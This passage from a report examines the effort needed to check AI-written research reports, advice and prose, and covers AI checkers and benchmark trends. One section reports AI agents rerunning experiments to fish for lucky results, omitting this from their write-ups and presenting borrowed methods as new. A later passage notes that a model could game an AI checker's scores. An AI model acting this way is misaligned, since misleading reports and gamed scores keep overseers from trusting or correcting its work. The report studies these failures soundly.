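Human authors misrepresent their sources too. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature, counting any claim that cites a source as a quotation, with or without quotation marks. They estimate that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way and that 8.0 percent seriously misrepresented the source.

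One serious error was the claim that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span. The cited sources did not mention the syndrome. A minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the original paper described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a paper for a result it had only repeated from another paper, as the report on school start times could have done with the 2014 trial.

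At these rates, a human-written report with 60 cited claims would contain about ten errors, five of them serious. If sources failed to support 30 percent of the claims, as in the test of GPT-4o, 18 would be unsupported. The comparison is rough because the human figures come mostly from people checking journal articles against their sources, while the AI figures cover web pages and rely on automatic judges. The human error rate also varies widely, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent.

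The rate has not improved since the 1980s. Better journals had slightly fewer errors, but the relationship was weak. Checkers agreed fairly well on what counted as an error, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that measured it, compared with 0.62 for the book summaries described earlier. Baethge and Jergas say that double-checking a quotation is often straightforward, so the errors probably survive because few people do it.

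An AI report that cites its sources correctly can also repeat human errors. For example, it may take a result from the introduction of a journal article that misquoted the original study. The checker therefore has to trace each important claim back to the original study, which may mean opening two or three papers for one sentence.

### Checking the report as a whole

A report can mislead even when every citation is correct. Suppose five good studies have examined school start times and grades. Three small ones found an improvement, and two large ones found no change. A report that describes only the three small studies will pass a check of every sentence, but its conclusion will be too optimistic.

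To find the other two studies, the checker has to search independently of the report. A recent review by someone else is a good starting point, because its reference list shows what the report could have included. Searching for phrases such as "no effect" helps find contrary results. The checker then has to decide how much weight each study deserves, which requires knowing what makes a study in that field reliable.

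DeepTRACE tested balance by asking each system 168 debate questions, many worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for that side and one against. GPT-5's research agent gave one-sided answers to 55 percent of the questions, and Copilot to 95 percent. Because one statement on each side was enough to pass, the share of answers that weighed both sides properly was probably lower than the share that passed.

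The last step is to check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) provides rare figures on this. Kosmos is an AI system that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes a scientific report. Its developers asked scientists to judge the accuracy of 102 statements from three reports.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
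| Finding from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, or an interpretation that combines them | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The scientists did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so they had to do their own analysis or literature search. This takes more work than following a citation but can reveal that the cited paper was a poor choice. The percentages imply that 11 of 19 synthesis statements were accurate. With so few statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

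One of the reports contains an error of synthesis. Kosmos studied chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, instead of making new ones. The data supported the measured changes, and the researchers' unpublished study that Kosmos was trying to reproduce had nearly identical results. But the dataset recorded only the amounts present at one time, and ruling out new production would have required measuring how fast the brains were making each chemical. A reader could check every number in the report and still miss this error, though a biochemist might notice it at once.

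### Research reports that overstate their own results

AI agents also write reports on experiments they have run themselves. The main source for such a report is the record of the experiments, so the checker needs the code and logs as well as the cited papers.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI described a test of whether AI models could invent a new way to train other models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method appeared to achieve 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

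Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. A method with a 5 percent chance of looking successful in one run has a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. The researchers discovered them by examining the transcripts, in which Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

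The write-ups also gave the impression that the methods were new. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on the human one without saying so. The researchers noticed that the model had searched the code for the method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye say that the first two write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a check of each sentence might have found little wrong. The errors were omissions, and finding them took people who knew the earlier research and could read the logs. Owen and Bye don't say how many hours this took, but they write that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which undercuts the value of using it.

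Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used an even more demanding check. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished human papers, with six days and $3,000 to run the model for each paper. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one of the agent's papers scored 2 and the other 1.

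The agent's conclusions went too far, although it had not hidden or misrepresented its data and had supplied code to reproduce every result. In one paper, it tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect unusual data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the code would have confirmed the results without revealing the mistake.

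The agent's papers also cited fewer works than the human-written ones, 36 against 69 and 16 against 52. A short reference list is a reason to search for omissions, though it doesn't prove that anything important is missing.

Finding these problems required reviewers who had spent months on the same questions, and the reviews took them days. Kirgis and colleagues say this is why they could study only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review avoids some of that bias but is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees judged the same NeurIPS submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of them.

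### The hours for a report with 60 cited claims

The table estimates the work of checking a report like the one on school start times, assuming that each claim cites a different source. All the minutes are illustrative.

| Part of the check | Minutes per claim | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the source exists and matches the reference | 1 | 60 |
| Open the full text and find the passage | 5 | 300 |
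| Compare strength, population and conditions | 4 | 240 |
| Judge whether it is the right source | 2 | 120 |
| Search for missing and contrary studies | – | 180 |
| Judge whether the conclusion follows | – | 120 |
| **Total** | | **1,020** |

The check takes 17 hours. An assistant could do the first six, someone with training in research methods the next four, and a subject expert the remaining seven. If 15 percent of the sources are unavailable, as in DeepTRACE, the district would have to obtain nine papers, adding $360 at $40 each. A library may be able to get them for less, but this can take days.

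Writing the report from scratch might take 40 hours: eight to search for studies, 20 to read 80 papers and 12 to write. The reading time is based on Mitchener and colleagues' assumption of 15 minutes per paper, which is fast for a careful reading. These figures give a checking ratio of 0.43.

Most published review times are much shorter because the reviews cover less. The student reviewers in *FactReview* spent about 96 minutes on a whole paper, less than a tenth of the 17 hours. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking AI answers to background questions took 10 to 60 minutes per review. Those answers were much shorter than a full report, and three of the four AI models gave no citations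 to check.

Exact page numbers would reduce the work, as with the bus report. If they cut the time to find a passage from five minutes to two, the check would take 14 hours.

If the district can spare only one day, the checker could fully check the 15 claims that matter most to the recommendation, which takes three hours without page numbers. Searching for missing studies and judging the conclusion would take another five hours. With 45 more minutes, the checker could also confirm that the other 45 sources exist.

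## Checking essays, advice and other prose

A checker can open the sources cited in a research report, but most essays, emails and business advice cite nothing, and much of their content isn't factual. The checker can still look up the facts and follow the reasoning, but competent readers disagree about judgement, tone and whether a text suits its purpose.

### One paragraph of business advice

Suppose the owner of a café that sells 2,000 coffees a month asks an AI system how to cope with a rent increase, and gets this answer:

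> Your rent of $5,000 goes up by 8 percent in March. The two other cafés on your street charge $4.50 for a coffee, and you charge $4. Matching them would bring in another $1,000 a month, which more than covers the increase. Your regulars won't mind an extra 50 cents. Raise the price now, and put up a cheerful sign.

| Part of the advice | Kind | Check | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rent goes up by 8 percent | Fact | Read the lease | The clause on rent |
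| The other cafés charge $4.50 | Fact | Look at their menus | The prices |
| Another $1,000 covers the rent | Reasoning | Redo the sum and look for assumptions | The sum, if sales stay the same |
| Regulars won't mind | Prediction | Look at sales after the last increase | Sales over the next few months |
| Raise the price now | Judgement | Compare it with other options | Partly the outcome, partly how much risk the owner will accept |
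| Put up a cheerful sign | Tone | Read the sign as a customer would | Only the owner's preference |

The facts take about ten minutes, most of it spent walking to the other cafés. The arithmetic is right, because 2,000 coffees at an extra 50 cents bring in $1,000 and the rent goes up by only $400. But it assumes that the café will sell as many coffees as before. If the ingredients cost $1 a cup, the profit per cup rises from $3 to $3.50. The café now makes $6,000 a month on coffee and needs $6,400 to cover the new rent, so it has to sell at least

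$$\frac{6400}{3.50}\approx 1{,}829$$

coffees. The owner comes out ahead as long as sales fall by less than 8.6 percent. That is a more useful prediction than "regulars won't mind", because the owner can compare it with what happened after the last price increase.

Two experienced consultants could agree on all of this and still give different advice. One might recommend raising the price at once, while the other might suggest trying shorter opening hours first, for fear of permanently losing regulars. Further checking wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because they know the same facts but weigh the risk differently.

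A checker has to assess both the facts and the reasoning in an essay. If an essay argues that people read less because libraries lend fewer books, the checker can look up the lending figures, which may take longer than writing the sentence did. The checker also has to notice the unstated assumption that people haven't started buying books instead.

### Advice that only the outcome can settle

The café owner will learn how customers react only after raising the price. Even then the result may be unclear, because the owner can't see how many coffees the café would have sold at $4. If sales are down 10 percent in June, the cause could be the price, roadworks outside or a new café around the corner.

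One outcome is also weak evidence about the adviser, since good advice sometimes fails and bad advice sometimes works. Suppose an AI system's recommendations work 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A user would need nearly 200 independent recommendations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, and few café owners make that many pricing decisions.

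The owner could shorten the wait by raising the price of large coffees only and checking sales after four weeks. This trial won't show whether regulars gradually stop coming over a year, but it can reveal a sharp fall in sales while the decision is still easy to reverse. A consultant who has seen many cafés raise their prices might foresee the result sooner, for a fee. Without a trial or a consultant, the checker can establish only whether the facts are right, whether the reasoning holds and which predictions the advice depends on.

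### How long professional fact-checkers take

Newsrooms that check every story before publication give some idea of how long it takes to check the facts in prose. Wisconsin Watch's *We take facts seriously at the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism* (2016) reports that an editor or another fact-checker typically spends eight to 12 hours with the reporter, verifying every word of a story. Checking a major package, including its photographs and other multimedia, takes at least two full days. PublicSource's *Fact checking* says that checking adds hours to days to the time it takes another small newsroom to publish each story.

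Including the reporter's time, the check at Wisconsin Watch takes 16 to 24 hours of work. If we assume for illustration that the story took 120 hours to report and write, the checking ratio is between 0.13 and 0.2. An AI-written essay without sources would probably take longer to check, because nobody can point to the interview or document behind each sentence.

In-house fact-checkers interviewed for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) also verify every line. They start with the claims that will take longest to investigate, the reverse of the order suggested earlier for code. They probably do this because a newsroom will correct any errors and publish the story anyway, and an expert may take days to return a call.

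For opinions, these fact-checkers look at the context around the argument to make sure it is "right and mainstream", as one put it. This is a weaker check than looking up a fact, because whether an opinion is mainstream doesn't determine whether it is right.

The time needed to check a claim varies widely. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), volunteers' checking times fell into two groups, probably because some claims were easy and others needed detailed investigation. Volunteers could use common sense to reject a claim about a shark swimming on a Houston freeway. For a claim about sales, a professional would check the year, find out how shops and online retailers count purchases, and break the figures down by country. The volunteers also judged poorly how difficult a claim was to check. Someone who estimates checking time from a few easy claims could therefore badly underestimate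 the total time needed.

Fact-checkers who publish verdicts on other people's claims have more steps to complete. NYU Tandon's *True or false* lists them as selecting a claim, putting it in context, consulting data and experts, writing up the results, choosing a rating and distributing the report.

Fact-checkers' verdicts are usually consistent. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared two US organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, on 749 claims that both had checked. After adjusting for minor differences in their ratings, it found that their verdicts conflicted on one claim. Both organisations choose which claims to check, so they may avoid those that are hardest to settle.

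### What it costs to write and check a false article

Writing a plausible article has become far cheaper than checking one. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven AI models write false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, such as vaccine policy and inflation. The models invented an article in half of the tasks and distorted a real one in the other half. An AI fact-checker with web search then checked the claims. The table gives average costs per article in US cents.

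| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking: web searches | Checking: language model | Checking: total | Checking divided by writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 14.36 | 7.24 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 13.79 | 6.87 | 20.67 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 10.51 | 6.35 | 16.87 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 9.44 | 6.03 | 15.48 | 4 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 11.46 | 6.40 | 17.86 | 12 |

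Searching accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of checking, because the fact-checker had to look for evidence on statements that the models could simply make up. Each search cost 2.5 cents, even if it found nothing, which was more than the cost of writing the average article. Checking the average article took four or five searches.

The ratios in the last column vary mainly because some models are cheaper to run. Gemini's articles cost 33 times as much to write as Grok's, while Grok's cost only 40 percent more to check than Gemini's. The ratios in this column use the AI model's writing cost instead of a person's, so they are not checking ratios.

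They are also estimates for an AI fact-checker, based on its activity and list prices. At $25 an hour, 18 cents pays for about 26 seconds of a person's time. A newsroom fact-checker working for eight hours at that rate would cost $200, over a thousand times as much, but would do a far more thorough check.

The AI fact-checker didn't always reach a verdict. Huang and colleagues rated the articles on a five-step scale of expected checking effort:

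1. Less than a minute.
2. A few public sources.
3. Hours of research or specialist reading.
4. An expert or restricted data.
5. Several claims that need an expert, some of which may be impossible to verify.

Using only the text, an AI judge rated how hard each article looked to check. Groups of articles with higher ratings tended to contain more claims for which the fact-checker found too little evidence. Although the ratings measure only apparent difficulty, they could help an editor decide which claims to send to an expert.

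Distorted versions of real articles can be especially deceptive. The fact-checker found support for 83 percent of the claims in versions produced by one method, compared with 97 percent in the originals. Someone who checks only a few claims could easily find nothing wrong, so it is better to compare the article with the original.

In the invented articles, 52 to 90 percent of the institutions were real, depending on the model, but only 5 to 36 percent of the named people and 2 to 6 percent of the contact details were. Looking up the person quoted is therefore a better quick check than confirming that the institution exists. Ordinary AI-written prose probably contains fewer invented people, because these models had instructions to mislead.

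### How experts grade open-ended work

Experts take a long time to judge the quality of professional work, and they often disagree. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare AI and human versions of the same task without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The 109 minutes given earlier is the average for an expert's first review of a task, so later comparisons on the same task were probably quicker.

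Each model's results required nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. At an hour per comparison, that is nearly 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. Grading student writing against detailed criteria also takes teachers a long time. For this reason, *Exposía* (2026), a study of students' research proposals, has a second set of grades for the drafts but not for the final versions.

In the 71 percent agreement between *GDPval* graders, a case where one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner counts as half an agreement. Two graders tossing coins would agree about 50 percent of the time, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

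Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to review tasks where GPT-5's version had lost to the human one. The new expert preferred GPT-5's version in 23 percent of these ratings and judged it acceptable but weaker in about half. About 29 percent of the ratings called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that called it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. Someone who only needed usable work could therefore have accepted about seven in ten of the losing versions, but someone who couldn't risk a catastrophic mistake would still have had to review them all.

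*MKA* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, used a similar measure and found 99.8 percent agreement between human graders. The graders decided whether an output met specific criteria, such as having a required field or a calculated value within a given tolerance. Three graders were unanimous on 99.7 percent of the criteria.

Experts therefore agree much more readily on narrow questions than on which of two pieces of work is better. Choosing the criteria still takes judgement, though. For the café, "states the date of the rent increase" is an easy criterion to grade, but an answer could meet it and a dozen like it and still recommend the wrong price.

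Later versions of *GDPval* provide less evidence about human checking because AI models judge the work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses blind comparisons to give each model a chess-style Elo rating. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a panel of three AI models has made these comparisons since June 2026, replacing a single AI judge. *DAYJOB* (2026), another benchmark of professional work, notes that grading open-ended work with AI judges and lists of criteria is now common.

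A rating based on comparisons shows which version the judges preferred, but that version may still not be good enough to use. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1,857. On the standard Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51 percent of comparisons, and the lead is smaller than each rating's margin of error of about 25 points.

### When prose is quick to check

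Many everyday texts need none of this work. Suppose the café owner asks an AI system for a 150-word email that moves Tuesday's staff meeting to Thursday. The owner already knows the day, the time and the reason, so checking the draft takes only the 36 seconds needed to read it at 250 words a minute. If writing the email would have taken five minutes, the checking ratio is 0.12.

The owner can check the email against memory and can also notice omissions, because they know what the staff need to hear. Tone is equally easy to judge because only the owner has to be satisfied with it, even though two experts might disagree about whether the email is too informal.

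Mistakes in such an email also take little time to correct, so a quick read is enough for most people. Suppose an error takes one minute to find, and correcting it after sending takes ten minutes longer than correcting it in the draft. Under Lijo's model, described earlier, searching for errors is then worthwhile only if more than one email in ten contains one.

This works only for what the owner already knows. If the AI system adds that staff will receive an hour's pay for attending, the owner may miss the addition because it sounds reasonable, and promise the pay by accident when the message goes out. The quickest useful check is to look for anything in the draft that wasn't in the request, especially dates, amounts and promises.

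## Using AI to check AI output in each domain

In the earlier estimates, most of the time spent checking briefs, summaries and research reports goes into finding passages and comparing them with claims. An AI checker can do this in seconds or minutes, whatever the subject. If it were reliable in every domain, checking a legal brief would take little more work than running a test suite, and much of the difference between domains would disappear.

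A checker's usefulness depends on whether it can read the reference, whether its mistakes differ from the writer's, and whether anyone has measured its false passes and false alarms. Checkers often have incomplete access to the reference. AI citation checkers did badly on page numbers, partly because many free copies of court decisions omit them. VeriFact, which checks text against the medical record, can't detect errors in the record itself. A checker with no source can judge only whether a claim sounds plausible, and AI-written errors usually sound plausible.

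In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a checker into a system that answers legal questions. One copy of a model drafts an answer from eight passages returned by a search. A second copy judges whether the cited passage supports each claim in the draft. It sees the question, the passages and the draft, but not the first copy's reasoning, which might lead it to accept a mistake.

Two annotators with legal training judged 148 of these claims. The checker found 88 percent of the claims they considered poorly supported, and they agreed with 80 percent of its flags. One flagged claim was that a marketing agreement "does not address ownership of intellectual property". The draft cited a clause about sharing revenue, which doesn't support the claim. The claim could still be true, but someone would have to search the whole agreement to find out.

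In one version of the system, the model had to rewrite any draft that the checker scored below 0.95. Nearly every draft failed, and the answers got worse with each rewrite. The share of answers with the right conclusion and traceable citations was 48.1 percent, compared with 70.8 percent when the system did not act on the checker's scores. With a checker of this quality, it is better to send the flags to a person than directly back to the model.

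### What a flag is worth

Suppose an AI checker reviews 1,000 citations, finds 84 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound citations. These illustrative rates are better overall than those of the citation checkers described earlier. GPT-5 found the same share of errors but wrongly flagged roughly 40 percent of sound citations, while Claude Code wrongly flagged about 7 percent but found fewer errors.

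| | 5% of citations wrong | 1% of citations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 50 | 10 |
| Errors found | 42 | About 8 |
| Errors missed | 8 | About 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Flags for a person to settle | 137 | About 107 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 8% |
| Hours to settle the flags, at 10 minutes each | 23 | 18 |

Checking all 1,000 citations by hand at the same pace would take 167 hours, so the checker saves most of the work. But the number of flags hardly falls when the writer makes fewer errors, because nearly all the citations are sound either way. At a 1 percent error rate, about 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms, and a person who has just dismissed ten in a row may not look closely at the next.

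The share of correct flags in a published test is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will perform on other work. If a third of the citations were wrong, about 80 percent of the same checker's flags would be correct. Someone choosing a checker needs to know the share of errors it catches and the share of correct items it wrongly flags, and needs an estimate of how often the writer makes errors.

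Errors the checker misses remain even if a person resolves every flag correctly. If 5 percent of citations are wrong and errors are independent, a brief with 40 citations has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error. Correcting the flagged errors reduces this to 27 percent. That may be good enough for a background memo, but a lawyer who files the brief would still have to check the unflagged citations.

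Sampling the unflagged citations is possible but slow. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes about 300 checks that find no error to show that less than 1 percent of them are wrong. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours, more than twice the time spent on the flagged citations. In this example, 8 of the 863 unflagged citations are wrong, so a random 300 would very likely include at least one of them and the check would fail.

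A firm can measure a checker's detection rates by planting known errors in documents that people have already checked. If the checker finds 84 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 76 and 90 percent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An invented case in a nonexistent law report series is much easier to detect than a real case that doesn't quite support the sentence citing it.

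### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A model that has learned the usual 30-day appeal deadline but not the exception for federal agencies may write the wrong deadline into a memo, and a copy of the same model may then accept it. A proof assistant doesn't have this problem because it applies fixed rules.

In the legal system that Qian and colleagues tested, the writer and the checker were copies of the same model, and the checker missed 12 percent of the poorly supported claims in the drafts. They acknowledge that hiding the writer's reasoning does not stop a model from favouring its own output. To reduce this bias, they used another company's model to score the finished answers. But they did not repeat the checking test with a model from another family, so some or all of the missed claims could be ones that any model would miss.

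Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. In Demir's test with court holdings, described earlier, the second model agreed with about half of Gemini's wrong choices. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two models would rarely have picked the same wrong option out of six. This is only indirect evidence about AI checkers, because the models were choosing holdings rather than checking a finished text.

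In Zhang and colleagues' study of summaries, the human reviewer rejected as false alarms about a fifth of the flags that all five models agreed on.

A second checker is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the example with 50 wrong citations, the first checker misses 8. If a second checker with the same error rates misses errors independently, only about 1 wrong citation gets past both, but the second checker would also raise about 86 new false alarms. If it misses half of the errors that the first one missed, 4 get past both. An identical copy of the first checker could miss all 8.

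Adding a different kind of check, such as a database lookup or a recalculation, is usually better than adding another model. Either can fail too, but a lookup won't pass an invented legal case just because its name resembles a real one.

### Whether AI will narrow or widen the differences

AI checkers could make the domains more alike, but training could have the opposite effect. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei predicts that AI will master every task that is possible to solve and easy to check, which he calls "verifier's law". The prediction rests on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, a check scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

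Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The score closely reflects quality.
5. The score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system, has searched for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. A program can confirm that none of them overlap and measure the outer hexagon, so AlphaEvolve can try many arrangements and build on the best. Pricing advice for a café mostly can't be checked and improved this way.

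If the law holds, AI will make the fewest errors in work that is already easy to check, such as formal proofs and well-tested code. An AI checker might extend this to legal citations, because it makes each check fast and can run thousands at once. But it would make the score less accurate, and a model trained on the verdicts of the earlier example's checker could raise its score by making the kinds of error that the checker misses. An AI checker also cannot create agreement about what a good solution is.

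Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved them. But researchers tend to build benchmarks from tasks that a program can score. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. Success on them shows that AI can master checkable tasks, but is little evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

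In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) expects AI checking to help most where checking is now costly, which would narrow the differences in cost between domains. He suggests that models may be better at refereeing than at writing. He also predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing whether Claude, Gemini and GPT found the facts accurate, the argument consistent, the central idea novel and the writing readable. Agreement between the three models would be weaker evidence than it appears if they share mistakes, and their judgments of novelty would depend on how much earlier work each had searched.

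Cunningham also sketches a model in which cheap checking and cheap generation make each other more valuable. Suppose an idea is worth anything from $0 to $1,000, with every amount equally likely, and checking it reveals the amount. The best strategy is to keep checking ideas until one is worth at least $\sigma$, the point at which another check would cost as much as it gains on average. If a check costs $c$ and the next idea is worth $X$, then

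$$E[\max(X-\sigma,\,0)] = c.$$

| | Check costs $125 | Check costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at an idea worth at least | $500 | $800 |
| Average gain with one idea, after paying for checks | $375 | $480 |
| Average gain with ten ideas, after paying for checks | $500 | $792 |

Nine more ideas add $125 when checks are expensive and $312 when they are cheap. A company that uses AI to generate dozens of product ideas therefore has a strong reason to look for cheaper ways to test them. In the model, a check reveals an idea's true worth, but an AI checker can give only an opinion about most product ideas.

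Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes the two agent-written research papers, described earlier, that expert reviewers rejected. Those papers show a weakness in one model at one time, but showing that the gap is growing would take repeated measurements of both kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

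### What METR and OpenAI measured

METR also found that AI is stronger where checking is easy. According to its *June 2026 progress report*, AI agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify, as it is when rewriting existing software or looking for security holes. They do much worse on tasks that need strategic judgement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figures from November. In mostly software work, the length of task that a model completes half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours of skilled human work on new tasks with checkable answers.

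Progress on open-ended work is harder to quantify. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its staff judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design is passable but not good enough for METR to use.

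These verdicts show improvement, but nobody can compare a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" with a tenfold increase in hours, so the gap between the two kinds of task may be growing or shrinking. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. This is a reason to doubt that AI checkers will soon help much with essays and other work that has no answer key. It doesn't refute Cunningham's suggestion, because the models might be even worse at writing such arguments than at scoring them.

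OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Everyday research work is messier than a benchmark, so these figures are evidence that AI is also improving quickly on tasks that are not easily checked.

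OpenAI's agents still perform well below the level benchmarks suggest. Naam compares the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time with an estimate based on METR's data and a general index of AI ability. The estimate for September is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The 80 percent standard is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible as described, even a perfect agent could only just meet it.

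Checkability alone doesn't explain where OpenAI's agents succeed. They completed 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks writing code to run models for users. Code is usually easy to test, so the second figure should be high if checkability were all that mattered. But this kind of code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, while monitoring may involve many similar, routine decisions. The tasks may also differ in length and in how clear their instructions are.

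Such differences matter when deciding whether to use AI for a task, even if checking takes the same share of the time. Suppose checking takes 27 percent as long as doing the task, as in *GDPval*, and a person redoes every failed task from scratch. At a 79 percent success rate, checking and redoing together take 48 percent as long as doing everything by hand. At a 25 percent success rate, they take 102 percent as long, so the person would save time by not using the AI.
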